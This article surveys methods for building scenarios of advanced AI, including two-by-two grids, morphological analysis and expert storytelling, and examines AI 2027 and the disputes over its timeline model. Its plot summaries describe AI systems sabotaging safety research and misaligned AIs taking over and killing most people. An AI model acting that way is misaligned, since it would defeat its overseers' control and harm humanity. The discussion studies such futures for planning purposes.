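# Combinatorial and narrative methods for building scenarios of advanced AI

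## Scenarios, forecasts and the space of possible AI futures

A scenario describes one possible future for exploration or planning, without necessarily claiming that it is likely. A forecast is a claim about how likely something is. It specifies an event or quantity, a date and, ideally, a probability. An example is "There is a 30% chance that AI systems will do nearly all AI research by 2030." With enough such forecasts, anyone can check whether events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. A scenario might begin, "In 2030 AI systems do nearly all AI research, one company is far ahead of the others, and Washington and Beijing no longer discuss the subject." The writer has made no mistake if 2030 turns out differently, because the scenario is meant to prompt a planner to ask what she would do in that world and whether she would regret what she is doing now.

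Governments now publish scenarios of this kind for AI. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures, from a slowdown to a take-off, and treats their likelihood as out of scope. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) at the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, describe four in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They don't assign probabilities either. Forecasters also distinguish scenarios from forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) divide forecasting techniques into statistical ones, which extrapolate from data, and judgmental ones, which collect people's estimates. They class scenario analysis separately, as an auxiliary technique.

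### Why AI planners use scenarios

Forecasting works for some AI questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data on one agreed measure to extrapolate from.

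Forecasters normally start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Most of the questions that worry AI planners lack one because, as Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, explains, the arrival of transformative AI has no precedent. Bringing skilled forecasters and subject experts together has not solved this problem. In a long tournament on existential risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups debated for months with incentives to persuade each other, but their estimates of AI risk did not converge.

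The uncertainties also interact, so a planner can't settle them one at a time. For example, the best time for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to arrive may depend on how hard it is to make safe. A later arrival looks better when timing is considered alone, but Convergence Analysis points out that an early arrival might be better if safety is easy, because the benefits would come sooner.

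The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by an international team of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to act, in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Evidence also goes out of date quickly, and so can rules based on it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that leading models can finish on their own about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites its figures, which rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026.

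Planners who use scenarios still have to judge likelihood. A strategy that works in every scenario would be ideal, but most work in some and fail in others. Convergence Analysis concedes that someone must then decide which group of scenarios is more probable. Scenarios help at that stage by identifying the right question to forecast.

### Where the methods came from

The story-based tradition began in American military planning in the 1950s. DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, explained that defence analysts mostly used "scenario" for the political and military events leading up to a crisis. The best-known writer of such stories was RAND's Herman Kahn. His book *On Thermonuclear War*, as Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts, followed hypothetical nuclear wars through the casualties to how ordinary survivors would live and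 rebuild. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and according to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, Shell's planners drew on the institute's expertise when they began studying alternative futures in 1967. In one of the scenarios Shell issued in January 1973, as summarised in Harvard Business Review's *Living in the Futures* (2013), a late response to an energy shortage sent oil prices spiralling upward while producer governments nationalised the industry. The real price shock came the next winter, and the scenario method became famous. Shell issued eight scenarios that year, however, so the resemblance between one of them and later events is modest evidence of foresight. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives in Oxford, also argues that management writers mythologised the episode, and that Shell used its scenarios to promote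 a picture of oil's future that suited the company.

The combinatorial tradition comes from Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology. He wanted a way to survey every possible solution to a problem whose parts he could name but not measure. He devised the morphological box, a table in which each column lists the states that one factor can take. Picking one state from every column gives a configuration, and the box contains all of them, including combinations nobody would have thought of. Ritchey, in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that Zwicky applied the approach to classifying astronomical objects, to jet and rocket propulsion and to the law of space travel, and promoted it from the 1940s until his death in 1974. The modern method, general morphological analysis, also removes configurations that contain a contradictory pair of states.

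Cross-impact analysis began in 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked whether a forecast could be based on people's judgments of how future events will affect one another. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, they first applied the idea in *Future*, a game made for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company, which gave away thousands of copies as promotional gifts. Later work included *Research on Cross-Impact Techniques with Applications to Selected Problems* (Gordon, Rochberg and Enzer, 1970), which covered economics, political science and technology assessment. Early versions of the method estimated how much the occurrence of one event would change the probability of another. Cross-impact balances, a later variant, instead scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders the others.

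### The two-by-two grid

The first scenario format most planners encounter is much smaller than Zwicky's box. In it, a group chooses the two uncertainties it considers most important, takes two extremes of each, and writes a story for each of the four combinations.

In *The future of AI in the world of work and at the workplace*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, built four scenarios for 2035, using geopolitical tension and the social acceptance of AI as axes. The scenarios came out of a single participatory workshop, according to the Committee's *Outcome of Foresight workshops*.

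| | High social acceptance of AI | Low social acceptance of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Low geopolitical tension** | Artificial Intelligence for all | AI in spite of us |
| **High geopolitical tension** | AI for us | AI for the few |

The grid produces futures that differ. In "AI for us", defence needs drive AI development, trade blocs restrict exports and climate policy loses priority, yet workers help design the AI they use and work shorter hours for the same pay. In "AI in spite of us", the world is calm and companies use AI everywhere, but most people distrust it, and governments use it to stop unrest before it spreads.

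But a grid of four boxes can vary only two factors independently, so any other factor has to change along with one of them. Employers and workers negotiate well over AI in both high-acceptance stories, and negotiation has collapsed in both low-acceptance ones. The grid therefore leaves out a plausible future in which workers like AI but were never consulted about it. The speed of AI progress is not an axis, so the grid can't show whether a policy that copes with slow progress would also cope with fast progress. The grid also has no box for moderate tension.

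Shell had found another weakness decades earlier. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes a grid that he and his colleagues at Shell's French company made around 1970, crossing large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil regime. It yielded only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". But it led the planners to study how the uncertainties were related, and they began to see that some apparently open questions were already settled. Wack compares this to monsoon rain on the upper Ganges: once it has fallen, a flood will follow downstream within days.

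### Sixteen configurations, and then millions

A slightly larger example shows how the combinatorial and narrative methods work. It has four factors, each with two possible states in 2030. "The frontier" means the most capable AI systems in existence. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Factor | One state | The other state |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Automated: AI systems do nearly all of it | Not automated: people still do an essential share |
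| Race at the frontier | One clear front-runner | A close race among several developers |
| US–China relations | Escalating rivalry | A binding agreement on AI |
| Open-weight models | Match the frontier | Lag the frontier |

All four factors fall within the uncertainties that the Government Office for Science uses, which include AI capability, the concentration of frontier development, open versus closed systems, and global cooperation. One of its scenarios, "Open Frontier", translates easily into research that is not automated, a close race, rivalry, and open-weight models that match the frontier. "Slow Burn" is in the middle of the cooperation scale, with continued competition but no serious escalation, and a factor with only two states can't represent that. This simplification is deliberate, because two states per factor keep the example small enough to check by hand.

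The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of states. If factor *i* has *mᵢ* states and there are *n* factors, then

N = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

which here is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. This set of 16 is the scenario space. A fifth two-state factor doubles it to 32, and a third state for each of the original four raises it to 81. The Government Office for Science now scores six uncertainties on a five-point scale, which allows 15,625 configurations, of which it wrote up five.

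Convergence Analysis examines two research papers with larger scenario spaces. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether EU competition law would still work under different AI developments, used four factors with 3 states each and one with 6, which gives 486 combinations. They abandoned the combinations and mostly assessed each factor separately, which misses how the factors interact. Kilian and colleagues, in a study of risks from advanced AI, listed 14 factors with a total of 47 states, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. Reviewing each for one minute would take nearly 29 years without breaks. Convergence Analysis estimates that the limit for reasoning through every case directly is around four to six factors.

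### What to ask of a scenario set

Nobody can write 15 million scenarios, so every method must choose a few. A good set covers the range of futures that matter, and each scenario in it is internally consistent. The set also gives readers an accurate sense of how likely those futures are, and its intended audience understands it and acts on it.

The coverage of a scenario set is how much of the range of relevant futures it represents. Two official sets from the same year differ in coverage. Hobbs and colleagues, working with information up to October 2025, include a future in which AI stays at roughly its present level until 2030. The Government Office for Science, publishing in June 2026, includes no such future, because even the lowest score on its capability scale means systems substantially better than today's. The later set may reflect later evidence. Still, a ministry would prepare for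 a plateau only if it planned from the first set.

Internal consistency means that no part of a scenario contradicts another. In the four-factor example, "one clear front-runner" seems to conflict with "open-weight models match the frontier", because if anyone can download a model as good as the best, it is hard to see who is ahead. The two could be compatible, though, if the front-runner is the one publishing its models. A strict judge would delete the pair and a lenient one would keep it, so the judgement affects which futures the scenarios cover. The Government Office for Science makes a similar judgement in its scenarios, which generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this.

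Honest probabilities are the hardest to secure, because readers can supply their own when scenarios come without numbers. Someone who sees one take-off among five scenarios may give it a one-in-five chance, though the Office chose the five for variety and usefulness. A vivid story can also make its events feel likelier than they are, and Avin (2024) warns in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that popular fiction can anchor people to extreme or misleading pictures of AI. The label "plausible", which every published set relies on, is also a loose probability judgement.

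A set of scenarios can meet the other criteria and still not be understood or acted on. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methoden der Zukunfts- und Szenarioanalyse*, a German survey of scenario methods, list comprehensibility and reception among their quality criteria alongside plausibility and consistency. Wack describes the classic case, Shell's first group-wide set, which had four scenarios: business as usual, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, low economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. He judged the set wide-ranging and internally consistent, but top management could do nothing with it. These managers routinely risked millions on exploratory wells, but for drilling they had geological theory and comparable sites, while the scenarios gave them only raw uncertainty. The planners therefore studied the main actors one at a time. They found that Iran's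 oil reserves would start to shrink relative to production under all four scenarios, and concluded that its government would stop expanding output and push for higher prices instead. Managers could plan for this whichever scenario they believed.

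## Free-form expert storytelling

Shell's planners produced something their managers could use by asking what Iran's government would do next. Narrative elicitation is a method based on that kind of question. An organiser asks experts to write or tell a plausible course of events without a fixed grid of factors, so they can introduce each factor when it becomes relevant. Two of the best-known AI stories are now old enough to compare with what happened.

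### Write, attack, rewrite

The writer first chooses a start, nearly always the present, and an end, which may be a date or an event such as the arrival of superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task). She writes the first period, perhaps six months, then treats it as history while writing the second. At each step, she asks what the people in the story would plausibly do next, given everything that has happened so far.

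In the four-factor example, someone using the table can write down "AI research: automated" without explaining how that happened. A story writer starts in a world where people still do an essential share of the research, so she has to decide which tasks the AI systems take over first, who inside the company notices, and whether anyone in Washington or Beijing hears about it. Her story will end up in one of the sixteen configurations, but she doesn't choose which one in advance.

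After someone writes a story, other people criticise it. In June 2021 Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo ran a two-day online workshop of this kind for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Under the plan in AI Impacts' *Vignettes Workshop* (2021), participants wrote short future histories, criticised the implausible parts of each other's, revised them and repeated the process. A critic might ask whether the US government would stand by at a given point, or why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build AI agents. Participants didn't need literary skill, and some could attend just to criticise. The aim was for participants to understand their own views better, and adding a story to the public collection was optional. In their announcement, the organisers assessed an earlier, smaller trial only as "fun and interesting". Six weeks after the workshop, Kokotajlo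 published "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story that made his reputation as a forecaster.

When a decision could go either way, a writer can also branch the story by keeping everything up to that point and writing two continuations.

In 2024 Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting platform, ran a more structured workshop with colleagues. Each participant wrote a story in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. Groups of three then reviewed, discussed and revised the stories. For each story, the readers considered when they would expect superintelligence if they had seen the events come true up to a given stage. They considered similar questions about the chance that AI disempowers humanity and the chance of a good future.

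The question shows which events in a story would help settle a disagreement. Suppose one reader's median date for superintelligence (the year she thinks it is as likely to come before as after) is 2040, and another's is 2030. In stage two of the story, AI systems do most of the coding at one company. If both readers would move their median to 2029 after seeing that happen, they disagree mainly about whether stage two will happen, and they can look for early evidence of it. If the first reader would still say 2040, they disagree about what comes afterwards, and evidence about coding won't settle it.

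Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey thought the day was a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop mostly got people to do something they had been meaning to do anyway. Romeo Dean and a colleague then ran a slightly modified version for a student AI safety group. They dropped the questions about dates and doom, which they thought improved the session. They also added forecasts on seven AI benchmarks, but decided afterwards that three would have been enough. The organisers disagreed about whether the conditional questions were worth the time, and they did not measure whether anyone's forecasts improved.

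### How five authors made *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dean went on to co-write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most widely read AI scenario so far. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the middle of 2025. By early 2027 its systems have nearly automated coding. China steals the leading model, which tightens the race, and during that year the AI systems improve their own successors until they are superintelligent. After staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research and a memo leaks to the *New York Times*, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it spends a few months moving to a safer design, and its AIs turn out to share their makers' goals.

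Lifland described the work on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a great deal to the story's success. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it all and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

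A writer who always picks the most likely next event will produce a story that is too calm. Lifland's example is a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. In each single month the likeliest outcome is that nothing happens, so a month-by-month story never contains it. But over three years the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

or two in three. The authors tried to correct for this by including some surprising events, and Lifland now thinks they should have included more. They knew that each particular surprise was improbable, as any detailed story must be. They had to give the AIs specific goals, for instance, and as Lifland remembers it they put the chance of the goals they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%.

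The authors say they had no particular ending in mind when they wrote the first one, the race. They added the second to show what success might look like, and partly because they feared that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. For a while they tried to write a good ending that would still work if a delay of two or three months wasn't enough to make AI safe, but they gave up because they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic to them. They learned from the failure which part of the problem they had no answer to, though it doesn't prove that no such future exists. Their next big scenario, *AI 2040*, grew out of that attempt.

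Five research supplements accompany the story, and the authors used them in different ways. The forecast of computing power came early, and they copied its numbers into the story. For the AIs' goals, they listed hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, came late, when changing the year to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the text. Those models therefore mostly served to explain the authors' reasoning, though one helped them space out the milestones. Kokotajlo's median date was about 2027 when they started. It moved later before publication, but they kept the story's original timeline. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

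### The quarrel over the timeline model

The most detailed criticism was of the model behind the date. The model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can finish with 80% reliability to the length the modellers thought sufficient for a superhuman coder. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code.

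The modellers gave roughly 40% of the weight to a curve in which task length doubles at regular intervals. They gave about as much to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The time needed for *n* doublings is

t(n) = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

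As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and t(n) approaches 45 months, so the curve passes every task length in under four years. This limit doesn't depend on the starting point. As titotal pointed out, an AI that began with tasks of one nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. Titotal granted that a modeller could defend the curve as an approximation over a short stretch. But the result depended heavily on the 10% figure, and the modellers had given it no range of uncertainty.

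The critique ends with six curves that arguably fit the same data and put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to never. titotal endorsed none of them and was fine with people sketching possible futures, but objected to "treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research" and attaching them to a gripping story, because readers were making life decisions based on the combination.

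Other critics also thought the rigour was partly for show. In *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, Davies argued that the scenario repeatedly cites reports that contain no evidence for the predictions attached to them. A reader summed up the wider dispute on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded. By that account, the economist Tyler Cowen thought the work should have gone to a journal, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered that the public argument was the peer review. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, called the work narrative masquerading as forecasting.

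AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) conceded some of this. It thanked titotal for finding a bug that by itself moved the median date by nine months, and the group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. All the corrections together moved the median in this version of the model, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group also said it liked the six curves.

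They kept the superexponential curve, though, and argued that they should have given it more weight. METR measures a task by how long it takes a human, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. They also rejected the advice not to base decisions on such models, because they think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. A student deciding whether to go to law school is already betting on when AI will transform the economy, even if she never estimates a date.

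If, as Lifland's account suggests, the timeline model mostly explained a date that was already in the story, a bug in its code does not undermine the story's order of events. But readers who thought the date came from the graphs had misunderstood, which is close to titotal's complaint.

The AI Futures Project has since changed its method in a way that may fit titotal's criticisms. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from task length: nobody knows what length corresponds to automated coding, and people disagree strongly about how far the curve bends upward. The project now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and uses company revenue as a third method.

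### The record so far

When Scott Alexander introduced the 2025 story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in the 2021 one, then listed exceptions. A reader assessed the 2021 story more fully in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), grading every prediction in its chapters on 2022 to 2024.

| Chapter | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
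|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The totals here are the sums of the rows; the published table has 8 and 6 in the last two columns, which is an addition error. By these totals, 54% of the predictions were completely correct, and the share fell for later years. The grader spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Some items were vague, such as "The hype is building", which counted as a prediction for 2022.

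Kokotajlo correctly predicted some developments that few people expected in 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote that language models would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves before answering, then work in teams that he called bureaucracies. He also came close on the computing power of the largest training run of 2024. Looking back on the story in an interview for *Asterisk* magazine, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had reasoned from existing technology to the obvious next step and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

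His biggest error was about propaganda. In the story, widespread AI persuasion and censorship split the internet along ideological lines, so that by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives use separate technology. He also predicted that new chip factories would ease the shortage in 2024, but most of those projects were late. He expected AI agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He underestimated chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026, when chatbots already had billions.

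The several gradings of *AI 2027* measure different things. In the autumn of 2025 a reader found that the best AI model had come within three percentage points of the story's August score on a test of operating a computer, a month late (*Checking in on AI-2027*). AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the authors' own grading of the story's first year, based on 15 numerical predictions. It estimates that, overall, the quantities moved at about 65% of the pace in the story. The median across all 15 predictions is 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category.

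They judged most of the story's qualitative claims to be on pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5%, well below the story's 85% for mid-2025. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the story's $18 billion. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other, whereas OpenBrain was three to nine months ahead in the story.

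A year after *AI 2027* was published, an independent reader sorted 53 of its predictions for the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026). Fourteen had come true, three were ahead of schedule, ten were on track and four were behind. The other 22 were either "emerging" or not yet testable. A headline figure of 27 out of 53 is accurate, but it includes the ten predictions that were only on track.

In the summer of 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from the calculation, so the rise partly reflects a different set of questions. They thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates their computing power, which had not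 happened. The leading American companies had also not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by that point in the scenario.

According to Nardo (2026) in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the technical predictions in both stories held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Writers can predict technical progress by extending existing trends, but they have no similar trend for predicting whether Beijing will merge its AI companies.

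### Why two good stories don't prove the method

People judge storytelling by the stories that became famous, but a fair assessment would include all the vignettes from the 2021 workshop. In one of these, posted by a reader who answered the workshop's announcement, AI-generated ideologies take over universities and cause small civil wars, and society struggles to keep making good chips. The two famous stories also share a lead author, so their success could reflect his judgement about AI, which he might have expressed just as well in a list of dated forecasts.

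Most of the 35 predictions in one story depend on whether AI progresses quickly, so they are not independent tests. If it does, a writer who assumed fast progress gets many predictions right because of that one assumption. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters, the general public and AI experts all expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In such a period, anyone who believed in fast progress would have looked accurate, whatever method they used.

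The accuracy of "What 2026 looks like" can be compared only roughly with that of forecasts made without a story. The annual State of AI Report (2026) publishes about ten such predictions each year and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 (48%) were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong, against 54% right for "What 2026 looks like". Kokotajlo's task was harder because he was looking up to about three years ahead rather than one. But his grader had to extract claims from a narrative, while the report's editors wrote predictions they could later check. The figures are too close, and were produced too differently, to favour either method.

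The chapters that made *AI 2027* famous, which run from the automation of AI research to human extinction, also remain untested. Kokotajlo told Collier that they involve more technological transitions than the 2021 story did, so they should be harder to get right. Part of what the authors graded for 2025 was already true when they published, and they admit it was easy to predict. A pace of 75% will have meant very little if AI research is automated late and the rest of the sequence fails to follow.

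### What a story holds that a grid doesn't

The two endings of *AI 2027* show what a grid would leave out. In both, AI systems do the research and the United States and China make a deal, so the endings match on two factors of the four-factor example, yet in one of them nearly everyone dies. They diverge at a committee's vote in 2027, and the outcome then depends on whether the American AIs share human goals when the deal is made. In the race ending, the AIs on both sides are misaligned, and the agreement that seems to end the danger completes their takeover. A planner could add a fifth factor for whether AI systems share human goals, but the grid would still not record the order of events. That order matters here because a treaty signed before the AIs' takeover would mean something quite different from one that the AIs help to write.

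Writing also forces the author to explain how events would come about. Kokotajlo told Collier that people sometimes dismiss a future as crazy, then write it out and find that each step makes sense. Sometimes a future seems plausible until they write it out and find plot holes they can't fix. Writing a scenario can also raise questions that nobody has asked yet. Kokotajlo began to wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and how companies would train them to answer, only because his story had reached a year in which millions of people were talking to them.

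The AI Futures Project applies the same test to policy and calls it "scenario scrutiny". Someone with a proposal for making advanced AI go well writes a concrete scenario around it and checks whether the scenario holds together. If the proposal is a binding agreement between the United States and China, the writer must explain why the side that is behind would sign and what happens when an inspector finds an undeclared data centre. In replies on the project's blog, its writers count it against a plan if it works only when a major actor behaves very much against its own interests, though a good argument that the actor will do so can still save the plan. One reader objected that leaders often act on ego or whim, and that analysts should expect rational behaviour only from governments with a steady record of it. Another noted that every concrete scenario settles who may decide and who can overrule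 them, usually without the writer arguing for that choice.

Assumptions of that kind are hard to see, even for the author. Kokotajlo now thinks that his forecast of a divided internet rested on the politics of 2021, when many technology companies seemed to be on the left and to moderate content accordingly. He extended that trend for five years, but companies stopped moderating that way, and some changed sides. In a table, the politics of technology companies would have been a factor with at least two states, and whoever built the table would have had to consider both.

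A single story also covers few possible futures. Both endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to the vote, including an intelligence explosion in 2027, so they give a planner no information about a slower decade. The authors hoped other people would cover other futures and offered prizes for alternative scenarios. titotal wrote one, "Slopworld", but did not present it as a forecast. Lifland told AXRP that he was disappointed by how few good alternatives appeared, given how many people had read the original. A story of this quality takes months of work, and the work involved also kept the authors from moving the date when their own estimates changed.

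Finally, a writer who knows the ending can invent a past that leads to it. The slowdown ending began from the wish to show success, and Lifland agrees that humanity gets luckier in it than it should, because the safer design works though the company has only a few months to check. The race ending is less exposed to this problem because the authors wrote its first version forwards, but they then discarded that draft and rewrote the story knowing where the first draft had gone. The conditional question from the 2024 workshop could help if readers saw the stages one at a time, since a reader who has seen only stage two doesn't know which ending the writer wants. If several such readers predict something very different from what happens in stage three, the writer should check whether that stage follows from stage two or is there because the ending needs it.

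## General morphological analysis: listing every combination and removing contradictions

In general morphological analysis (GMA), a group lists every combination that its factors allow, removes those that contradict themselves, and then decides which of the rest are worth writing a story about. A writer who starts with a story about AI covers only one combination, or two if the story branches. Three groups that have applied GMA to advanced AI removed the contradictions in very different ways.

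### Judging pairs instead of whole futures

*Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) lists the five steps Zwicky set out in 1966: stating the problem precisely, finding every factor that might matter to the solution, building the morphological box, examining every configuration in it, and choosing the best ones and putting them into practice.

Ritchey illustrates the box with energy conversion, a problem Zwicky worked on himself. Energy starts in one of five forms (kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal or nuclear), passes through one of the five, and is stored in one of the five. This makes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 configurations, few enough for an engineer to go through one by one. Kinetic–electrical–chemical describes a hydroelectric dam that charges a battery, and chemical–thermal–kinetic describes an engine that spins up a flywheel.

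Policy problems quickly produce too many configurations to examine one by one. When Ritchey's employer, the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, studied the future of Sweden's bomb shelters in the 1990s, ten factors gave more than 100,000 configurations. Analysts can reduce the work by checking pairs of states for contradictions. If two states contradict each other, analysts can discard every configuration containing both without examining each one. Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland developed this idea independently and published it in the 1980s. Ritchey named it cross-consistency assessment.

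If there are *n* factors and factor *i* has *mᵢ* states, the number of pairs to judge is

P = Σ mᵢ × mⱼ, summed over every pair of factors with i < j

The four-factor example has six pairs of factors, each with 2 × 2 = 4 pairs of states, so P = 24. That is more than the 16 configurations, and checking pairs saves work only in larger boxes.

| Factors | Pairs (two states each) | Configurations (two states each) | Pairs (four states each) | Configurations (four states each) |
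|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 96 | 256 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 240 | 4,096 |
| 9 | 144 | 512 | 576 | 262,144 |
| 14 | 364 | 16,384 | 1,456 | 268,435,456 |

The number of pairs of states to judge grows roughly with the square of the number of factors, while every new factor multiplies the number of configurations. Ruling out one pair removes N / (mᵢ × mⱼ) of the N configurations, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the numbers of states of the two factors. If both factors have four states, that is a sixteenth of the total.

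### What the group asks

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes how a group does this. A facilitator with no stake in the problem takes the factors two at a time and asks whether they directly constrain each other. If they don't, the group moves on. If they do, the facilitator asks whether each pair of their states can coexist, and the group marks the pair as possible, possible but borderline, or impossible. As Ritchey explains elsewhere, the group judges only whether the two states fit together, so nobody has to say which causes which.

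The word "directly" prevents a common mistake. Suppose a group strikes out "research automated" together with "open-weight models match the frontier", arguing that automated research will put one company far ahead, with no downloadable model as good as its own. This argument depends on a third factor, the race at the frontier. If automation leaves several developers about equally advanced, one of them could still publish its models, yet the group has deleted that future too. Ritchey warns that newcomers often over-constrain their morphological models in this way because they look for a contradiction in every block.

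He distinguishes three kinds of reason for striking out a pair. A logical exclusion follows from what the words mean. In the shelter study, giving priority to "only largest cities" contradicted giving everyone shelters of the same quality, and no evidence could have reconciled the two. An empirical exclusion rests on what people know about the world. A disaster-planning study in Kobe struck out preventing earthquakes because nobody can do that yet. A normative exclusion reflects what the group thinks ought to happen. Swedish fire chiefs ruled out giving rescue services specialised equipment without the training to use it. This was possible, and similar mismatches had caused trouble before, but the chiefs considered it bad policy.

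The difference matters for scenarios because a future that a group dislikes or finds uninteresting can still happen. Ritchey accepts normative exclusions only if the group labels them clearly. He also wants people to write down their reason for every non-obvious judgement as they make it, including judgements that allow a pair, since they soon forget and clients will ask. With that record, an outsider can find a judgement she disagrees with and see what changes if she reverses it. The record can't show whether another group would have judged the same way. In 1998 Ritchey's agency was planning to test that by giving identical boxes to different groups and comparing their assessments.

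The first attempt at the assessment usually exposes problems in the factors. Participants discover that they meant different things by the same word, or that two neighbouring states get the same marks everywhere and could be merged. Ritchey and his colleagues call the assessment a "garbage detector" for this reason. Most of their models keep between 1% and 10% of the configurations. Ritchey notes that models of the long-term future often keep far more, because people can rule out so little about it with confidence.

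### The sixteen configurations, checked

Two exclusions seem reasonable in the four-factor example. The first rules out "research not automated" with "escalating rivalry", on the empirical ground that Washington and Beijing won't treat AI as a race for national survival until AI is speeding up its own development. The second rules out "one clear front-runner" with "open-weight models match the frontier". That pair is logically contradictory only if "front-runner" means a company whose models are better than any its rivals can obtain, as it does in this example.

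| | Front-runner, open models match | Front-runner, open models lag | Close race, open models match | Close race, open models lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated, rivalry** | out | kept | kept | kept |
| **Automated, agreement** | out | kept | kept | kept |
| **Not automated, rivalry** | out | out | out | out |
| **Not automated, agreement** | out | kept | kept | kept |

Each exclusion removes four configurations, and one configuration contains both forbidden pairs, so 16 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 9 survive.

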